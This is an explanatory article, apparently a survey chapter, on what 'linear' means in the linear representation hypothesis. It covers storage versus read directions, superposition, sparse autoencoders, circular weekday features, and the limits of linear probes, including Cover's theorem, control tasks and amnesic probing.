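# Defining linear features by how later layers read them

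## What layers store, and how later layers read it

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does by analyzing the numbers inside it. Much of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is usually stated as the claim that the intermediate layers of a language model store features linearly (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*). A feature is a variable that depends on the input, such as whether a text is about cats or how cheerful it is. Researchers rely on the hypothesis when they search a model for a concept or steer it by shifting its internal state in a chosen direction.

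But "linearly" may describe how a feature gets into a layer's numbers or how something later gets it out, and these are different calculations. Understanding why requires a rough picture of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

### The residual stream

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. Each layer then computes another list of the same length and adds it on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation vector. Small models use a few hundred numbers per position and large ones can use tens of thousands, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Many later papers use that paper's description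 of the residual stream.

A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream, which does no processing of its own, so whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons cancel information this way. Their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so they read something from the stream and add back its negative.

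### How a layer reads the stream

In this literature, reading means taking a dot product, which is multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Multiplying an activation vector by a matrix takes many dot products at once, so every matrix that takes its input from the stream is a collection of directions along which a layer measures the activation vector.

In the MLP, each neuron has such a direction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the computation one neuron at a time in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Given an activation vector x, a neuron with input vector r and output vector w computes the dot product r · x, applies a nonlinear function g, and adds g(r · x) times w to the stream. A simple choice of g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many newer models use gated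 MLPs, where a neuron's value comes from two dot products instead of one. A gated neuron's contribution is still its value times one fixed vector, a row of the output matrix (*Weight Patching*, 2026).

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has three input matrices. The query matrix reads the current position, and the key matrix reads that position and all earlier ones. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's position. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights determine how much the head takes from each position. The value matrix reads the content to be taken, and an output matrix writes the weighted total into the stream at the current position. The queries and keys are linear in the stream, but the score is not, because it multiplies one by the other.

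The network ends with the unembedding, a matrix with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final activation vector with the direction for "Paris" gives the score, or logit, of "Paris" as the next token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the unembedding, together with the normalisation just before it, as the model's final linear readout.

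That normalisation is the only operation between the stream and the linear map, and it occurs before every reading, not only the last. Layer normalisation subtracts the average entry from each entry, divides by the standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned constants. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is fixed and can be merged into the next matrix. The division multiplies the whole vector by a factor that depends on the input. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that RMSNorm has usually replaced layer normalisation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, a reading returns a feature's value multiplied by a factor that all readings at that position share.

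Some recent designs, such as the hyper-connections in *mHC* (2025), widen the residual stream into several parallel streams. Learned mappings, which depend partly on the input, combine these streams into the vector that a layer receives. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to multi-stream designs.

### An example with two features

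Suppose that an activation vector has only two entries, and that the model stores two features in it, cat and happy. To store a feature, the model adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by the feature's value. This fixed vector is the feature's write vector. Let the write vector of cat be (1, 0) and that of happy (1, 1). For a text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3, the activation vector is

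2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3).

A later layer can recover cat's value, 2, by taking the dot product of the activations, (5, 3), with (1, −1), since 5 − 3 = 2. The dot product with (0, 1) gives happy's value, 3. A vector whose dot product with the activations gives a feature's value is called a read vector for that feature. Cat's write vector, (1, 0), is not a read vector for cat, because its dot product with the activations is 5. The extra 3 comes from happy, whose write vector also has a 1 in the first coordinate.

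| Vector used for reading | Dot product with cat's write vector (1, 0) | Dot product with happy's write vector (1, 1) | Dot product with the activation (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), cat's read vector | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1), happy's read vector | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0), cat's write vector | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A read vector must have a dot product of 1 with its own feature's write vector and 0 with every other feature's. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing that also uses a cat feature and a happy feature. The two write vectors are not perpendicular to each other, but the read vectors still recover both features perfectly because each is perpendicular to the *other* feature's write vector.

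The right way to read cat therefore depends on happy's write vector as well as cat's. If happy's write vector were (1, 0.5), cat's write vector could stay the same, but its read vector would have to become (1, −2).

The angle between the two write vectors is also less meaningful than it looks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe for word embeddings that one can apply a random linear transformation to the stored vectors, apply its inverse to the weights that follow, and end up with an identical model. Take the transformation that keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (1, 1) to (0, 1). The write vectors are now perpendicular, each one doubles as its own read vector, and every reading comes out as before. (Normalisation narrows this freedom roughly to rotations.)

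In the example, normalisation changes the values that are read but preserves their ratio. The root mean square of (5, 3) is about 4.12, so RMSNorm, leaving out its learned constants, turns the vector into roughly (1.213, 0.728). The read vectors then give 0.485 and 0.728 instead of 2 and 3, which is still a ratio of 2 to 3.

In a transformer, (1, −1) could be the input vector of an MLP neuron or one of the directions in a query matrix. A neuron with that input vector receives cat alone, whereas a neuron with the input vector (1, 0) receives the sum of cat and happy. The same calculation works between any two layers, however far apart. Elhage and colleagues (2021) multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

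### More features than dimensions

Cat and happy can both be read without error because there are two features and two dimensions. If we add a third feature, question, with the write vector (0, 1), no vector reads cat perfectly. The only vector whose dot product is 1 with cat's write vector (1, 0) and 0 with happy's (1, 1) is (1, −1), and its dot product with question's is −1. If the text has a question value of 4, the activation vector becomes (5, 7) and the cat reading drops from 2 to −2.

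Interference is the error that other active features add to a reading. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the interference here is negative because it lowers the result. It is zero for any text that is not a question. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, with write vectors that overlap. The write vectors in the two-feature example overlapped, but there was no superposition.

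There is some reason to expect superposition in real models. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and as many more neurons in later layers will read from it. The geometry also allows many features to share the stream. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Nearly perpendicular write vectors interfere only slightly, and they do so rarely if each feature is rarely active.

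*Toy Models of Superposition* shows this in very small networks. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

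These networks read each feature with its own write vector. This was a design choice, made partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction belongs to a feature. In the cat and happy example, the same choice gave a reading of 5 instead of 2. It works in the toy networks because they apply a learned constant and a ReLU after the dot product. For example, suppose the write vectors have length one and form a regular pentagon, and only one feature is active, with value 1. The readings are about 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and about −0.81 for the two distant ones. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A small negative constant removes the 0.31 readings, but it also lowers the correct one. A comparison network without the ReLU never used superposition. The paper calls it "very unclear" what one should generalise from such networks to real ones.

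### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also read an activation vector with a probe, a small model trained to predict a feature from activations. They run the network on many texts, label each text for the feature, and fit the probe to the resulting pairs of activations and labels. A linear probe consists of a read vector and a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), dates the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract features such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer. The survey adds that researchers should consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. In the example, a probe could learn (1, −1) from labelled texts even if no neuron in any later layer had that input vector.

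Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. It is a small separate network trained to reproduce activation vectors. Its first half, the encoder, has units called latents, usually many more than the activation vector has entries. To compute each latent's value, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with that latent's direction, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU or a similar function. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of fixed vectors, one per latent, each scaled by that latent's value. Training favors accurate copies with only a few latents active on any one input, in the hope that each latent will represent a single feature.

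In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah mentions an autoencoder that resolved 13 million features in a language model. He guesses that at least a hundred times as many remain, based on what the model knows about San Francisco's streets and coffee shops.

Decoder vectors correspond to write vectors, and encoder vectors correspond to read vectors. In practice, the two differ for the same latent, and Garg and colleagues note that this has caused some confusion about which is the "true" feature direction. They answer that a feature has both directions. However, the encoder is a researcher's tool, like a probe, and the network may read the feature along a different direction. The same is true of crosscoders, which share latents across several layers.

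### Three questions

Someone who calls the cat feature linear, then, may mean any of three things. The first is that the network stores cat by adding its value times a fixed write vector to the activation vector. The second is that an outside observer can decode cat by taking the dot product of the activations with some vector. The third is that the network's own later layers obtain cat through such a dot product.

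Researchers have not agreed on how much of this the word "linear" should cover. In the same Anthropic update, Olah considers expanding the definition of a linear representation to require that features be "almost linearly readable", but does not decide whether to do so.

The example answers the first question by stipulation and the second by arithmetic, but it cannot answer the third because it doesn't specify a later layer. Suppose every later neuron had the input vector (1, 0). The model would still store cat, and a probe would still find it, but each of those neurons would receive 5 for this text, the same as for a text with a cat value of 5 and no happiness.

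## Linear as a claim about storage

The storage reading got its usual form in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature has a write vector w, and when several features are active with values f₁, f₂ and so on, the activation vector is

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The cat and happy example followed this rule. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. Working out whether a text is about cats may take many nonlinear steps, but only the last step, from the feature values to the activation vector, has to be linear.

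The idea is older than the definition. In word embeddings from 2013, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if each word's vector were a sum that included a fixed gender vector. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) credits the 2022 paper with making the phrase popular, and counts two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

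Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this kind of storage. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template produces a larger number for a better match, so values that scale a direction arise easily. Second, using different directions for different features may help a network generalize beyond the examples it has seen. Third, a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly stored feature in a single step. The third reason is about reading, but they present it as a benefit of linear storage, not as part of the definition.

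The definition needs very little geometry, because angles can change completely while the storage claim stays true, as they did for the transformed cat and happy vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that read vectors transform differently from write vectors. If every activation vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, a write vector w becomes Aw, but a read vector has to be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

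The weak point of the linear representation hypothesis is the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and that apparent counterexamples can be interpreted as linear representations of "more exotic features". Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute, and evidence that one model represents one feature linearly is little evidence about other features or other models.

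### Olah's two conditions

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, revised the definition. He now thought it conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second claim and stated it as two conditions.

The first condition is composition as addition, which means that when two features are present, the activation vector is the sum of what each would contribute alone, as when cat's (2, 0) and happy's (3, 3) gave (5, 3). A network that stored cat as (2, 0) in sad texts and (0, 2) in happy ones would break this condition, because cat's contribution would depend on whether happy was present.

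The second condition is intensity as scaling. If cat's value doubles from 2 to 4, its contribution goes from (2, 0) to (4, 0), which is longer but points the same way. A network that stored a faint cat as (1, 0) and a strong one as (0, 1) would break this condition. Lee and colleagues list a possible real case. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that GRUs, an older recurrent design, encode a token's position in concentric layers like an onion's. If distance from the center encodes position, a longer vector means a different position rather than more of the same thing.

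Neither condition requires a feature to have only one direction. Suppose a model stores the day of the week in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday about 51 degrees around the circle at (0.62, 0.78), and the other days continuing around it. A text in which Monday is three times as intense would contribute (3, 0). Each day has its own ray from the origin, and distance along the ray represents intensity. Olah allows any such shape, or manifold, as long as it shrinks to a single point when the intensity falls to zero. He adds that addition works if the manifold is nearly perpendicular to other features, though this isn't strictly necessary.

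### What addition and scaling make possible

Olah considers mathematical linearity a much deeper property than one-dimensionality. If some features turn out to be multidimensional, he expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change. If representations are not mathematically linear, he says it is "back to the drawing board", starting with how to think about weights.

A matrix acts on each term of a sum separately. A neuron with input vector r receives r · x, and if x is a sum of features f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, this equals f₁(r · w₁) + f₂(r · w₂) + …. If w₁ is the vector for cat, r · w₁ measures how strongly cat drives the neuron, and it is the same for every text. Anyone who knows w₁ can compute this connection from the weights, without running the model. If cat's contribution changed with the rest of the text, the connection would have no fixed strength to compute.

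Steering relies on the same property. If a researcher adds 2 × (1, 0) to the activation vector (5, 3), it becomes (7, 3), the vector for a text with a cat value of 4 and an unchanged happy value of 3. In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues (2024) amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text moved toward the bridge. Olah argues that results like this were always evidence for mathematical linearity rather than for one-dimensional features. Steering toward Monday, or probing for it, selects one ray of the circle, and along that ray the feature behaves like a one-dimensional one. A successful intervention shows that adding a vector has the intended effect on the output, but it does not establish that the model builds its own activations from the same vectors.

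A sum also can't show how its parts are arranged. In an example from *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a network that adds a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same representation to a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. One remedy is to multiply the upper animal's vector by a matrix A and the lower animal's by a matrix B before adding. The result is still a sum of write vectors, but there are now two for duck, one for each position. So the storage view can handle order if "duck on top" and "duck underneath" count as separate features. This makes the list of features longer, and many of them are what Wattenberg and Viégas call echoes of the same concept. A dictionary trained on the activations would probably list them all separately.

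### Days and months on a circle

Olah wrote his revision in response to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish a truly multidimensional feature from a collection of smaller ones. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together, and irreducible otherwise. A location is reducible because latitude and longitude vary roughly independently, and a set of dog breeds is reducible because a dog has only one breed at a time.

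Real activations rarely meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned it into two scores. One is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share under any rotation. The other is the largest fraction of points that fit inside a narrow band. They grouped the latents of GPT-2 sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder vectors and scored each cluster. Three clusters in layer 7 formed circles, one each for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, and all three ranked in the top 28. Mistral 7B also had circles of days and months. In most of these clusters, the direction of greatest variation lay outside the circle and tracked intensity, which set the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone, which is what Olah's second condition predicts for a circular feature.

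To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 about weekdays and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems right, Mistral 7B got 31 and 125, and GPT-2 got 8 and 10. GPT-2 had the circles too, so storing the days in a circle isn't enough for a model to do arithmetic with them.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues then edited the activation vector at the word for the starting day or month. They fitted a plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the vector to another day's position in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to compute its answer, the answer should change to match the new day. In early layers this edit worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector with one from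 a prompt about the new day.

They measured success as the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a negative number means the new answer won on average. For weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral, the plane fitted directly to that layer gave −2.58, and the plane from the sparse autoencoder cluster, which had never been fitted to these prompts, gave −2.01. The autoencoder's plane transferred better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32 while the directly fitted plane gave 0.029, essentially no effect.

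Another experiment moved the edited point to positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral. The results indicated that the model used the point's angle to determine the day. Phrases can also land between the days on the circle. In layer 30, phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed closer to Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday.

These experiments are good evidence that Mistral and Llama compute with a two-dimensional object, but much weaker evidence that such objects are common. Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few that they could interpret, and they note that their definition is statistical and does not refer to what the model does with a feature. They do not think they have refuted linearity in Olah's sense, because each circle lies in a plane and the planes add. They restate superposition as a sum of many low-dimensional features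 in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Lee and colleagues nevertheless list the circles as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, because no single direction can represent a weekday. Yao and colleagues agree with them about the model but define linearity differently, so they count the same circles as compatible with it.

### Circles made of one-dimensional features

A circle doesn't always mean a multidimensional feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on lists recording which of 10,000 words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. Each word was a separate yes-or-no feature by construction, and the autoencoder had 1,000 dimensions to store them in. The write vectors of the twelve months still formed a circle, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. When "December" and "Christmas"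 occurred together, interference from the overlapping "December" vector helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas".

Prieto and colleagues contrast this with circles and maps that a network needs for a calculation. They trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another, using data in which no pair of cities occurred more than once. It learned the cities' coordinates anyway. Keeping only the directions that carried the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22%. They propose checking whether a shape matches the way its features co-occur. A match suggests overlapping one-dimensional features, while a shape without co-occurrence suggests coordinates.

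This check is not decisive for weekdays in a language model, because weekdays co-occur in text and the model also calculates with them. The position of "very late on Monday" fits Olah's view that continuity is a sign of a real multidimensional feature, but separate Monday and Tuesday features, both partly active, would produce a point in the same place.

Coordinates also don't fit well with the condition that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. If a city's location is one feature, doubling its vector gives a different city, not a more intense version of the same one. The condition holds only if latitude and longitude count as two features, each with its own intensity. The spirals that Lee and colleagues list from 2025, which include numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, raise a similar problem. On a flat spiral, the vectors for two numbers a full turn apart lie on the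 same ray and differ only in length. A spiral that also climbs in a third dimension avoids this because each number has its own ray.

### Is readability part of the definition?

Olah considered adding a third condition, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function can retrieve a feature's intensity up to some noise. He was unsure whether to include the condition or how to formalize it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a linear feature.

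For well-separated one-dimensional features, he says, it follows from the other properties. If write vectors have length one, the dot product of the activation vector with w₁ is

f₁ + f₂(w₁ · w₂) + f₃(w₁ · w₃) + …

Everything after f₁ is interference. With 20 other features active at value 1, and an overlap of 0.02 each, it is at most 0.4.

Separating storage from readability matters because the first doesn't guarantee the second. The earlier example with cat, happy and question satisfied both of Olah's conditions, but the cat reading was −2 instead of 2. Addition and scaling describe how the vector is built, and they don't limit how much the write vectors overlap. Garg and colleagues have since proved that readability is a stronger requirement than storage.

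On a manifold, overlap is unavoidable because nearby points are nearly parallel. In the weekday circle, the dot product of Tuesday's direction with Monday's is 0.62, and for neighboring months on a circle of twelve it is 0.87. A neuron that reads along Tuesday's direction therefore also responds to Monday and Wednesday. Adding a constant of −0.62 before a ReLU would give zero for both neighbors at intensity 1 and 0.38 for Tuesday. But Monday at intensity 2 would then produce 0.62, more than Tuesday at intensity 1. Choosing another direction doesn't help, because Monday's and Wednesday's directions span the plane, so a dot product that is zero for both is also zero for Tuesday. A later layer can read the plane's two coordinates, but it cannot isolate Tuesday's intensity with a single dot product.

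Olah suspects that models deal with this by bending manifolds into extra dimensions. Suppose the days also went around a second circle of the same size, in two further dimensions, at twice the speed. After rescaling the vectors to length one, the overlap between neighboring days would drop from 0.62 to 0.20. A researcher who plotted only the first two dimensions would see a clean circle and might dismiss the other two as noise, even though they reduce the overlap between Monday and Tuesday.

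The weekday experiments did not need such extra dimensions. Engels and colleagues averaged away everything outside the plane, and in early layers the edit still worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector. But the angle of a point in the plane determined Mistral's answer, and an angle is not a linear function of the activation vector.

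## Linear as a claim about what a probe can decode

Linear probes could still recover the two coordinates that determine a weekday's angle. Under the second reading of "linear", this alone makes the coordinates linear features, regardless of how the network built the activation vector or how later layers use it.

Garg and colleagues state the requirement exactly. A vector b recovers a feature on a set S of texts, up to an error ε, if

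|b · x − z| < ε

for every text in S, where x is the text's activation vector and z is the feature's value. The choice of S matters as much as the error. In the example with cat, happy and question, (1, −1) recovers cat perfectly only if S leaves out the questions. For yes-or-no features, researchers usually ask for less: a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in more dimensions, must have all the texts with the feature on one side and all the others on the other side. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* classes this as a weak form of linear representation.

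### Probes as thermometers

A researcher can test this claim without any theory of how the network works. Checking that cat is decodable requires only labeled texts and a probe, which takes little compute to fit, while checking that an activation vector is a sum of write vectors would require the whole list of features. The claim can also fail, because the probe may not predict the labels of texts it wasn't trained on.

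In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of several image-recognition networks without changing the networks. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth, dropping at almost every step, although training had directly pushed only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable.

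No layer can add information about the photograph. In Alain and Bengio's view, a network instead turns the information into a form that is convenient for computation, and a linear probe measures how far this process has progressed. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of computer code for the same picture. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture helps a person who has to run from the lion.

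Researchers have since probed language models for many properties, including sentiment and the state of a board game. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the method to parts of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states will work when patched into another computation.

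### How much a hyperplane can fit

A probe's accuracy on the texts used to fit it can be meaningless, and a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows when. Take N activation vectors with d entries each, in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to label them yes or no. As Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, shows, the number of these labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

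C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the old points extends to at least one separable labeling of the larger set. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d−1) of the labelings, and

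C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

In the plane, a line through the origin can separate all 4 labelings of two points, 6 of the 8 labelings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. In d dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can separate every labeling of up to d points and exactly half the labelings of 2d points. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner, who proved the result in two and three dimensions in 1826.

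For activation vectors with 4,096 entries, a hyperplane can separate every labeling of up to 4,096 texts and half of all labelings of 8,192. The share of labelings it can separate falls from about 98% at 8,000 texts to about 1% at 8,400. (Adding a constant to the probe counts as one more dimension.) A researcher who labeled 4,000 texts by flipping a coin could therefore fit a linear probe that got every label right.

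That probe would be right only half the time on new texts, which is why held-out data is essential. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also calculated how slowly random labels narrow the choice of hyperplane. If a hyperplane can separate three times as many randomly labeled texts as there are dimensions (12,288 texts here), about half of all new texts could still go on either side without any old text changing sides. Real features should be easier to learn, because texts that share a feature tend to cluster, which Cover's calculation doesn't account for.

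### Random labels on words

Held-out texts are less of a safeguard if they repeat the training words. Suppose each word always had the same activation vector, with 4,096 entries. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe could fit any yes-or-no labeling of 4,096 words, even a random one. It would then also label those words correctly in every new text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

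A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could learn almost any labeling of words. The linear probe also memorized a lot to reach 71.2% on the control task. Selectivity changed the comparison between layers too. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first, 96.6%, but higher selectivity, 31.4, so the first layer's lead may have come from word identities being easier to read there.

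Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but criticized this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text, but always has the same tag in the control task. The best control probe therefore only memorizes each word's tag, which makes the control unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control tasks misleadingly made one method look the least selective, while a different test had found the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. As the word-vector example shows, that assumption is wrong because a layer that stores word identities makes many random labelings of words decodable.

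Two alternatives account for a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. *Pareto Probing* (2020) evaluates the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and warns that a researcher can manipulate either measure when it is used alone.

Control tasks nevertheless remain in use. The 2025 work on African languages uses Hewitt and Liang's method, while the 2026 chain-of-thought experiments adapt it to test for a different shortcut. In those experiments, patching succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284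 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. This is strong evidence that the probes did not only track position, but a control cannot rule out shortcuts it was not designed to test.

### Decodable but not needed

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation actually encodes the property. But a network can encode a property without needing it, and two studies from 2020 looked for such cases.

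Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgments. They probed the trained networks for tense, using separate sentences in both tenses, and compared them with networks trained on equally many ordinary pairs. In one recurrent design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% for the past-tense network and 82.9% for the ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

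Memorized words can't explain this, because the words that carried the tense differed between the probe's training and test sentences. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, still above chance, for both the network that tense could help and the one it couldn't.

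Ravichander and colleagues also tried an artificial task, in which a network compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although less well in smaller networks. All these probes had a hidden layer, and none of the networks were transformers, so the experiments are evidence about decodability in general more than about linear decodability in current models. Ravichander and colleagues still see a use for probes when someone wants to reuse a network's representations for another task, because it then matters what information is available, regardless of how it got there.

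Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property and checking how the output changed. They worked with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They fitted a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions it used from the activation vectors, and fitted another to what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

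The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property | Linear probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
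| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not harm performance. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because deleting them removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and the random control did almost as much damage.

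Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, but with only six properties they could have detected only a very strong one. The phrase-boundary results are a better argument, but they don't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. When the word being predicted was hidden, as it mostly is in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than the random control did. Deletions in middle layers also affected word prediction, so BERT may use phrase boundaries before the last layer.

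The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers sometimes restore it. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. If a deletion does no damage, the network may therefore have recovered the property from something the classifiers missed.

Defenders of probing can accept all of this and add an intervention to the probe, as in the weekday experiments and the patching experiments of 2026. The probe then finds a candidate direction, and the intervention tests whether that direction affects the output.

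### Why should the decoder be linear?

Decodability means very little when there is no limit on the decoder. Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a layer that loses nothing about its input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions don't avoid this problem, even though they test the network's behavior.

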